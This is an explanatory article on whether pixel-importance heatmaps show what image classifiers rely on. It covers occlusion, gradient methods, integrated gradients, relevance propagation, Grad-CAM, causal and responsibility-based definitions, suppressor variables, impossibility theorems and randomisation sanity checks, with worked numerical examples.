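# Do pixel-importance heatmaps show what an image classifier uses?

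## How a pixel-importance heatmap is made

A pixel-importance heatmap is an image-sized map that scores each pixel or patch of a picture by its importance to one output of an image classifier. Zeiler and Fergus made a well-known early example in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They used a photograph of a Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, with a ball, and a neural network they had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They slid a grey square across the photograph, ran the network again at each position, and coloured that position by the probability the network gave to "Pomeranian". The probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

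When Zeiler and Fergus covered the Pomeranian's face with a grey square, the network's score for "Pomeranian" fell and the label changed, so the face pixels do cause the label. This doesn't show that the network recognises dog faces. It may be using the eyes, the texture of the fur, or some pattern that no person would pick out. Most heatmaps come from methods that never change a pixel, so they don't even establish that the marked pixels cause the decision.

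### From pixels to logits

The network in this example has eight layers. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes about 150,000 numbers. Every layer consists of units that do the same small calculation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, write as

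zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, then xⱼ = g(zⱼ)

Unit j multiplies each incoming number xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products and a constant bⱼ (the bias), and passes the total through a non-linear function g. The result xⱼ is the unit's activation. The function g is usually the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

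In the lower layers, a small set of weights called a filter moves across the whole image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The first layer of the Zeiler and Fergus network has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. The fifth layer has 256 maps, each 6 by 6. Two more layers follow, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, and then the network outputs one score per class, called a logit. Finally, softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated logits.

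A heatmap can explain either the logit or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit because a class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, add that probabilities level off near 1, so when two strong pieces of evidence appear together, each seems to contribute half as much as it would alone. Some maps, such as the Pomeranian one, show probabilities instead.

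A network feature is a pattern, between the pixels and the logits, that the network encodes in its internal activations and that later layers can use. It can be encoded as a single unit or as a direction (a weighted combination of units). To find out what each feature map in their network responded to, Zeiler and Fergus took its nine strongest activations over a large set of images and traced them back to the pixels that produced them. Maps in layer 2 responded to corners and coloured edges, those in layer 3 to text and textures such as mesh, those in layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varying poses. The top images for one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the tracing showed that the map responded to the grass in the background.

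Papers on heatmaps often use "input feature" to mean a pixel, which can be confusing. A pixel can affect the output without belonging to any one network feature, and the strongest feature may not be where the output is most sensitive. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus attribute a similar mismatch in another photograph to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once.

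### Gradient and input times gradient

An attribution method is a procedure that computes a heatmap from a network and an image. The simplest one starts from a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but Simonyan and colleagues point out that close to any particular image x₀ its logit S behaves roughly like one:

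S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

Each wᵢ is a gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as pixel i changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all of them in one pass from the logit back to the image. It multiplies by the weight at every connection, and at every ReLU by 1 if the unit was active and 0 if it was not. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute values of the gradients and gave each pixel the largest value among its three colour channels.

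They expected pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they entered a competition for locating objects in ImageNet photographs, using boxes derived from their heatmaps. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained only on class labels. But this result doesn't show that the heatmaps identify what the network used, since a heatmap can highlight the dog in a picture whether or not the network used the dog to classify it.

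A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For an image, zero may mean black, or the average colour if the programmer first subtracted the average image.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Both scores depend on the slope at the image itself, which can be zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and input times gradient are both zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

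Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline: the values that stand in for a pixel treated as absent, such as black, blur, noise or the mean colour. The method fades from the baseline image x′ to the real image x, takes the gradient at every stage, and averages:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and comparing the total score with S(x) − S(x′) shows whether the steps were fine enough.

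Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ each receive ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ receives nothing and x₂ receives 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, and for photographs they use a black image. Black pixels in the photograph then get no heat, however much the network relies on them, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. A dog's black coat, for example, would be missing from the map. With a mean-colour baseline, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey, pixels of that grey get no heat instead. Averaging over many training images as baselines reduces the problem, but it takes more computation and makes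 the comparison less simple.

### The three scores by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and its logit is S = 3a − 2b. At a = 1 and b = 2, the logit is 3 − 4 = −1. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the scores are as follows.

| Input | Value | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | (1 − 0) × 3 = 3 |
| b | 2 | −2 | 2 × (−2) = −4 | (2 − 0) × (−2) = −4 |

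The gradient ranks a above b by absolute value (3 against 2), while the other two methods rank b above a (4 against 3). Both rankings are correct. Raising a by 0.1 would add 0.3 to the logit, and raising b by 0.1 would subtract only 0.2, so the logit is more sensitive to a. But b contributed more to the logit's change from 0 to −1, because b's value was larger than a's.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls these two meanings of "important" local and global attribution, and illustrates them with two investments that return 1.05 and 10 times the stake. Local attribution ranks the second higher, because an extra coin earns more there. Global attribution measures how much of the final capital each investment supplied, which also depends on how much money went into each. "Important" has other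 meanings too, and heatmaps are rarely labeled with the one they use.

Input times gradient and integrated gradients agree in the table only because 3a − 2b has the same slope everywhere. In a deep network, the slope changes with the input, so the two methods can differ substantially.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues treat the output as a quantity to hand back down through the network. The relevance of the output unit is its score. Each unit j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in:

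share of unit i = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A unit that feeds several others adds up the shares of relevance it gets back from them, and the process repeats until it reaches the pixels. The relevances in every layer should sum to the same total, a property called conservation. In practice, some of the relevance is absorbed by the biases and by a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

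For 3a − 2b, the two terms are 3 and −4 and their total is −1, so a receives (3 / −1) × (−1) = 3 and b receives −4, as before. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation alone does not guarantee this result. They describe another rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Under that rule, a receives −3/7 and b receives −4/7. These add up to −1 as they should, but a appears to count against the class even though it raises the class score.

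In ReLU networks, there is little difference between Bach and colleagues' method and one based on derivatives. They presented it as distinct, and it does work for units that have no derivative. But Shrikumar and colleagues wrote out the basic rule across two successive layers and found that the activation of the middle unit cancels, because it appears in both a numerator and a denominator. This leaves the input multiplied by the weights along the path, which is input times gradient. (This assumes that the denominator includes the bias; rules that treat positive and negative terms separately behave differently.) Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence for networks in which every non-linearity is a ReLU. Agreement between the two methods on such a network therefore confirms nothing, because both compute the same heatmap.

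### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward sweep before it gets to the pixels. Their method runs the image forward, takes the logit of the chosen class, and computes its gradient with respect to the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer. It then averages each map's gradient over all positions to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero:

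αₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In VGG, a widely used classifier, the result is a 14 by 14 grid. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the smooth blobs in published figures come from enlarging the grid. The last step also removes all evidence against the class, so an input like b in the worked example would not appear in the heatmap.

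Grad-CAM maps distinguish between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" marks the cat and the map for "boxer" marks the dog. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that also discards negative signals as they pass back through each ReLU, gives nearly identical pictures for the two classes. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that the Grad-CAM map for the cat looked much like the one they got by covering parts of the photograph, but took far less computation. This is encouraging, though one photograph is limited evidence. Bau (2024) writes in *Salience Maps*, a teaching chapter, that Grad-CAM's averaging step has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it works well in practice.

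Transformers, a newer type of classifier, cut the image into patches and mix information between them according to attention weights. These weights look like a ready-made heatmap, and the attention rollout method multiplies them across the layers. Sarpong and Commey caution that different attention patterns can yield almost the same prediction, so the weights alone do not identify what the output depends on. They also describe a version of relevance propagation that covers the rest of the transformer's computation.

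### Changing the image and running it again

The grey square of Zeiler and Fergus is an example of occlusion, and its formula is the plainest of all:

S(x) − S(x with the patch replaced by a baseline)

For 3a − 2b, setting a to 0 changes the logit from −1 to −4, so the score for a is 3. Setting b to 0 changes it from −1 to 3, so the score for b is −4. Computing these scores takes three runs of the network and doesn't require knowing the formula for S.

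Occlusion is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed to see what the change causes. Unlike a patient, who cannot both take a drug and go without it on the same day, a trained classifier can be tested under both conditions. Anyone with a copy can run it on an image, cover some pixels with grey, and run it again. Because the weights stay fixed and the same input yields the same logits, the difference between the two outputs is exactly the effect of that change on that image. However, the effect of covering pixels with grey may differ from the effect of their absence.

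Bau notes that one occlusion map takes hundreds of runs of the classifier, and that the choice of mask is arbitrary because a circle or a blur would work as well as a grey square. Changing the patch size alone can also change the map. When Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on one photograph, only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject.

The other methods infer importance from the network's internals. The gradient, input times gradient, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM all work from a single forward run on the unaltered image. Integrated gradients falls in between. It runs the network on altered images, but it fades all the pixels together and never isolates one. Sundararajan and colleagues mention the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁ and nothing to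 x₂. Yet setting either input to zero brings the output to zero, so an input can get no heat even when the output depends on it.

Researchers disagree about how far the inferred scores count as causal. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) says that gradient explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them, and cannot directly provide causal explanations. Sarpong and Commey go further and class all gradient-based methods as associational unless extra assumptions hold. This seems too strong for a classifier whose every weight is known, because the gradient correctly gives the effect of a small enough change. But it may not be accurate for a change large enough for a person to see, which is usually what someone reading a heatmap has in mind.

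A textbook chapter, *Saliency Maps*, gives an example in which the methods disagree. A version of VGG labeled a photograph of a dog with a book "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. The gradient map marked the dog and some areas around the book. So did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM marked only the book. The chapter does not say which map is right, on the ground that there is no true explanation to compare them with. Part of the question is easy to test by covering the book, running the network again, and checking whether the logit for "greyhound" changes. The result is harder to interpret, because the network was trained on whole photographs, not partly covered ones.

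## What "important" can mean, and what can be proved about it

The methods behind the "greyhound" heatmaps measure different things, so the maps can disagree even if none contains a mistake. People mean at least five things by an "important" pixel. Ancona and colleagues distinguish two of them, local and global attribution. In the definitions below, S is the logit, x is the image and x′ is the baseline.

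- Local sensitivity is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ.
- Shares of the output are scores, one per pixel, that add up to S(x) − S(x′).
- A set of pixels is necessary if the decision changes when those pixels take their baseline values and all the others stay as they are.
- A set of pixels is sufficient if the decision stays the same when those pixels stay as they are and all the others take their baseline values.
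- A pixel is informative if its value is statistically associated with the true class, so that learning the value changes the probability of the class.

Anyone with a copy of the network can compute sensitivity, shares, necessity and sufficiency for a single image. Whether a pixel is informative depends on the whole collection of images and labels, not on the network.

### Two functions with the same heatmap

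Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 1 when a certain part of the picture is present and 0 when it is absent. The baseline is 0 for both. The classifier could compute OR (a + b − ab), which is 1 if at least one part is present, or AND (ab), which is 1 only if both are. For a picture with both parts, either function outputs 1.

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1, so a = b = t along the path. Under OR, the slope with respect to a is 1 − b = 1 − t, which averages ½. Under AND, the slope is b = t, which also averages ½. The slopes with respect to b have the same averages.

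Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, give the same numbers. The method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real ones, one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It then averages each input's changes over all possible orders. Under OR, whichever input is switched first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Under AND, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each input therefore averages ½ under both functions.

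| At a = 1, b = 1 | OR: a + b − ab | AND: ab |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Output after deleting either input | 1 | 0 |
| Is one input necessary? | No | Yes |
| Is one input sufficient? | Yes | No |

(With only two inputs, deleting b is the same as keeping only a, so a single run settles both questions.)

The same heatmap therefore fits opposite causal structures. Deleting one input leaves the output of OR unchanged, because the other input is enough, but reduces the output of AND to 0, because AND requires both. Any complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must still give a and b ½ each, because in both functions they are interchangeable and the total to divide is 1.

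The gradient and occlusion, which give the same scores here, do distinguish the two functions. But under OR, both methods give a and b a score of zero, even though the two inputs together account for the whole output. Occlusion tests whether a single patch is necessary, and neither of two patches is necessary when both carry the same evidence.

Real photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) describes a photograph of a cat in which the ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", as might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. With two inputs, each present or absent, four runs of the network cover every combination. The 14 by 14 grid of a Grad-CAM map has 196 cells, which gives about 10⁵⁹ combinations. Any heatmap has to summarise these with one number per cell, and which differences it loses depends on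 how it summarises them.

### The classifier as a causal model

Chockler and Halpern use the theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, to make necessity and sufficiency precise. They start from a causal model, a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the others. Following Mothilal and colleagues, they give an image classifier a model of depth two. Outside circumstances determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the output. The equation for the output is the entire network, and no pixel's equation includes another pixel. Intervening on a pixel means replacing its equation with a fixed value.

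Halpern's definition of an actual cause has three conditions. A set of pixel values is an actual cause of a label if:

1. the pixels have those values and the network gives that label;
2. the label would be different if those pixels had certain other values, possibly with some of the remaining pixels held at their actual values;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

When pixels do not influence one another, holding some of them fixed makes no difference. The second condition then becomes the everyday test of whether the label would have been different without these pixel values.

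Under AND, changing a alone turns the output to 0, so a = 1 is a cause by itself, and so is b = 1. Under OR, changing just one input leaves the output at 1, while changing both turns it to 0, so the cause is the pair and a = 1 is only part of it.

In Halpern's sense, pixel values explain a label across a set of images if fixing them produces the label in every image and fixing only some of them would not. At least one image in the set must also have both the values and the label, and in every such image at least one of the pixels must belong to an actual cause. For example, the set might contain four images, one for each combination of a and b being present or absent. Under OR, a = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever b is, so a = 1 is an explanation, and so is b = 1. Under AND, neither is enough alone, and the only explanation is a = 1 together with b = 1. By contrast, OR has a single cause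 made of both inputs, and AND has two causes of one input each.

Mothilal and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which some part of the explanation must be a complete actual cause in every such image. Chockler and Halpern object with the example of an election in which three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. Under the stricter rule, the only explanation of the victory is all three votes together, although any one of them would have secured it. For the cat, the only explanation would be the ears, nose, tail, paws and fur combined. Chockler and Halpern also prove that in the depth-two model, if the pixels are independent and some change to them would change the label, any minimal set that guarantees the label contains part of a cause, so the requirement about actual causes is automatically met.

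Few sets of pixels guarantee a label in every image, so Chockler and Halpern allow partial explanations, which meet the conditions with a certain probability. That probability depends on which images are considered. Tumours are rare in the general population, so nearly every brain scan gets the output "no tumor", and almost any single pixel seems to guarantee it. Chockler and Halpern suggest using scans of patients whom doctors suspected of having a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1. An explanation of "no tumor" would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

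Pixels are assumed not to influence one another, but Chockler and Halpern themselves think there may be causal connections between them, and want future methods to take these into account. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, argue that the assumption is accurate, because covering a cat's ear in a photograph leaves the pixels of the eye unchanged. This seems right for the input to a network, which an experimenter can set pixel by pixel. But ears and eyes usually appear together in the photographs the network learned from, and this correlation still matters for how it responds.

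The model's depth is a bigger limitation. Because the model represents the whole network as one equation, it has no variables for the network's internal activations. Finding a cause or an explanation therefore does not show which network feature, if any, its pixels belong to.

### Degree of responsibility

Causes and explanations are sets of pixels, while a heatmap needs a number for each pixel. Chockler and colleagues use the degree of responsibility, which is

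1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other pixels that someone has to mask first, with the label still unchanged, before masking this pixel changes the label. A pixel that changes the label by itself has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. A pixel that never changes it, whatever else is masked, gets 0.

Under AND, masking either input alone changes the output, so a and b each have a responsibility of 1. Under OR, masking one input changes the output only if the other is already masked, so k = 1 and each has a responsibility of ½. Responsibility can distinguish the two functions because its scores don't have to add up to the output. Under AND, they add up to 2, though the output is 1.

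The journal version of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) replaces this definition with "sufficient responsibility", which is 1 divided by the number of pixels in the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel. Under OR, a is sufficient alone and scores 1. Under AND, the smallest sufficient set has two members, so a scores ½. The earlier definition gave the opposite order, because 1/(k + 1) measures how close a pixel comes to being necessary, while the new score measures how close it comes to being sufficient. Someone reading a heatmap labeled "responsibility" would therefore have to know which definition its makers used. The journal version's own procedure for scoring blocks of pixels still computes 1/(k + 1), as an approximation, so for two blocks joined by AND it returns 1 where the new definition gives ½.

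The journal version also tests sufficiency in only one way, with every other pixel masked. Halpern's definition can be stricter, because the label must stay the same in every image of a chosen set, which may include all partial coverings of the photograph. Suppose a network gives a label when a is present and either b is absent or c is present. The label appears in the full image, where all three are present, and also with a alone, so a passes the single test. But the label disappears when a and b are present without c, so a fails Halpern's test if the set includes that image.

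Exact scores are impractical to compute for real images under either definition. The direct method checks every subset of pixels, and each additional pixel doubles the number of subsets. Programs that search for small sufficient sets therefore rely on approximations.

### An input that matters but carries no information

An input can also matter to the network without being informative about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made this point about brain recordings, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a very simple version of their example. The true class z is either +1 or −1. One input is the class plus some noise, a = z + n, and the other is the noise alone, b = n. The classifier computes

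f = a − b = z + n − n = z

and is always right. It needs b to cancel the noise in a. Yet b is independent of the class, and a classifier that had only b could do no better than guess. An input like b is a suppressor.

Suppose z is −1 and n is 3. Then a = 2, b = 3 and f = −1. The classifier's decision is the sign of f, and the baseline is 0.

| | a = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative about the class? | Yes | No |
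| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −3 |
| f after deleting this input | −3 (decision unchanged) | 2 (decision flips) |
| Necessary? | No | Yes |
| Sufficient? | No | Yes |

For this input, b is necessary and sufficient for the decision and a is neither, even though only a carries information about the class. Integrated gradients also gives b the larger score. The table would be different for other values of z and n, but the gradient with respect to b is always −1.

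Whether b affects the output also depends on what someone changes. Editing b alone changes f, but changing the noise n does not, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out about a similar example. If n rises from 3 to 5, then a becomes 4, b becomes 5, and f is still −1. An occlusion test corresponds to editing b alone, which never happens in the data the classifier was built for.

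Wilming and colleagues also analyse a more general case in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. The best possible classifier's weight on the suppressor, relative to its weight on the informative input, is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in a and b. If the noise in a is much larger than in b, the suppressor can have a much larger weight than the informative input. Haufe and colleagues list the methods known to assign importance to suppressors, including the gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values.

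Tests that remove pixels and measure how much worse the classifier does have the same problem. In the simple example, deleting b raises the classifier's average squared error from zero to the variance of the noise. A heatmap that highlights b would therefore score well on such a test.

Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather, or an object in front of the one to be classified could act as suppressors in photographs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give another example, a watermark that overlaps the object and is equally common in every class, and they ran an experiment with watermarks to see what heatmaps respond to. By contrast, a watermark that is more common in one class is informative, and a network can use it as a shortcut. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), it is hard to estimate how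 much suppressors distort heatmaps in practice, and the effect may differ considerably between applications.

### Whether important pixels must be informative

Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers conclude that a method should give an input a non-zero score only if the input is statistically associated with the true class. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most of what people want from heatmaps. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlighting healthy tissue may dismiss a good classifier that uses the tissue only to correct for something else. In a hiring system, a large score for a protected attribute such as sex could mean that the system discriminates, or that it uses the attribute to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs.

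Pattern, a method from the 2014 paper, does meet the condition in the example. It scores each input by its covariance with the classifier's output over the whole dataset. Since f = z, the covariance is 1 for a and 0 for b. Newer versions extend the method to non-linear models.

Others want a heatmap to describe the function the network computes, whatever the data look like. Chockler and colleagues write in the journal version that a good explanation should reveal what information a model uses, even when people would not find it intuitive. The rules Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for integrated gradients also concern only the function. Under one rule, an input must get a non-zero score if the image and the baseline differ only in that input and produce different outputs.

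No method can satisfy both requirements. The input (2, 3) differs from the baseline (2, 0) only in b, and f changes from 2 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so the rule of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a non-zero score for b. The statistical association property requires a score of zero, because b is independent of the class.

The statistical association property also excludes features other than suppressors. Suppose the true class depends on whether two patches have the same colour, and each patch is red or green with equal probability, independently of the other. Neither patch alone is associated with the class, so neither could count as important, though together they determine it. The suppressor is also informative in combination with another feature, since someone who knows that a is 2 can work out the class once they learn that b is 3.

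The description of the function seems the right one for judging whether the coloured pixels cause the decision, and a heatmap that left out b would be wrong about the classifier. But people often use a heatmap to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence. They then also need to know how the highlighted pixels relate to the class, which can't be calculated from the network alone. Haufe and colleagues accept that users have different needs. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs, for example, needs to know every input the model uses, including suppressors.

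### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairs like OR and AND exist for almost any question about how a network's output responds to one of its inputs. In the paper's setup, a user wants to know what happens to the output when input j changes by up to some amount δ. The question might be whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The user sees only the heatmap scores and has to choose between two possible answers.

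Their main theorem depends on the following assumptions.

- The method is complete. (If there are many baselines, their average output takes the place of S(x′).)
- The method is linear. If the function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The baseline value of input j, or at least one of its values if there are many, is more than δ away from the actual value.
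- The class of possible networks is rich enough. It has to include functions that behave in any chosen way within δ of the actual value and follow straight lines elsewhere.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values because both are complete and linear. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough for it to apply, since they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. The theorem does not cover the gradient or occlusion, whose scores do not generally add up to the change in output.

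A rule for turning the scores into an answer has a true positive rate, which is how often it detects a behaviour that is there, and a false positive rate, which is how often it reports one that isn't. In the worst case over all the networks in the class, no rule's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate, so the user could do equally well by ignoring the heatmap and tossing a coin.

The proof is by counterexample. For a function of one input, completeness fixes the score as f(x) − f(x′), which depends on the function's values at only two points. The function can therefore vary near x, as long as it still has the right value at the baseline. Suppose x is 1, the baseline is 0 and δ is 0.1. One function is f(x) = x. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then follows 2 − x, so it is falling at x = 1. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the baseline, so every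 complete method gives both a score of 1. But a small increase in the input from x = 1 raises the first function and lowers the second.

Linearity extends the argument from one input to many, because each input can have its own function without affecting the other inputs' scores. Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any behaviour near x with any score by changing the slope of the line outside the neighbourhood. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

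Bilodeau and colleagues show that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make an attribution method's scores a reliable guide to what the network would do if an input changed. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands, but integrated gradients satisfies both properties.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be better behaved than the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they are. One is a calculation for the family of functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for some range of baselines, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the functions.

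The other is an experiment. They trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles). They then changed individual pixels in 20 test images by up to 10% of the range of possible values. One task was to predict whether raising a pixel's value would increase the output, and the other was to find the pixels to which the output was unusually sensitive. On both tasks, integrated gradients, an approximation to Shapley values, the gradient and SmoothGrad were all close to random guessing. The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tables of data with around ten columns. The experiment tested single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap, so the results are less damaging for heatmaps than they may sound. But they suggest that the theorem isn't only about artificial functions.

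*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, complete and stable across retrainings of the network when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. ("Complete" here describes the ranking, not a sum of scores.) The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can rank correlated inputs differently. Averaging the scores over many models makes them more stable, but the average can no longer rank the inputs within a correlated group.

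### What the theorems leave possible

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient correctly separates inputs that affect the output from inputs that hardly do, if the change in the input is small enough. Complete and linear methods can still fail for such small changes, because a complete score always depends on the network's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the image. How small the change must be depends on the network. In the image experiment, the results were much the same when the largest change was only 1% of the range.

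For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on altered images. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least ε when a pixel's value rises by up to δ, and the output can never change more than L times as fast as the input. The user tries n random values in that range and concludes that the pixel matters if the output moves for any of them. This test never raises a false alarm about a pixel that has no effect, and the probability of catching one that matters is

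1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five runs have about a 92% chance of revealing it at least once.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together. For a ten-pixel watermark, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. They show that no test needs far fewer runs in the worst case, though faster tests may exist for networks with more structure.

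## Changing the network while the image stays the same

Researchers can keep the image the same and change the network, instead of running one network on thousands of altered images. If heatmaps show what a network uses, two networks that use different parts of the same photograph should get different heatmaps. An attribution method that produces the same heatmap for both does not show this difference.

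This kind of test can rule a method out, but it can't show that a method works. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because it would give every network a different heatmap. The test also works only if the two networks use different things, and most of the disagreement below is about whether they do.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the logits down to the first layer, until no trained weights remained. At each stage they computed heatmaps for the same photographs and compared them with the trained network's heatmaps.

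The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly did, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Randomising one layer at a time, with the others left unchanged, gave much the same result.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient are harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from before and after randomization using a rank correlation, which is high when two maps rank the pixels in nearly the same order. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still marked many of the same pixels, but whether a pixel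 counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

This happens because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or by its distance from the baseline. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers instead of gradients, the product mostly showed the structure of the image. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits on a background of zeros. Every background pixel scores zero whatever the network does, so the digit's shape is always visible.

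A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps for these networks differed substantially from those for properly trained ones. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The integrated gradients and input times gradient maps again showed the digit, but the signs of the scores differed.

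Adebayo and colleagues also noticed that some heatmaps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple formula that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. They explain why with a very small network. A single 3 by 3 filter w slides over a grey image, a ReLU follows, and the logit is the sum of all the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

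∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. In a uniform region the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so all the pixels get the same score. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the score. Edges can therefore appear in the heatmap even if the filter's weights are random.

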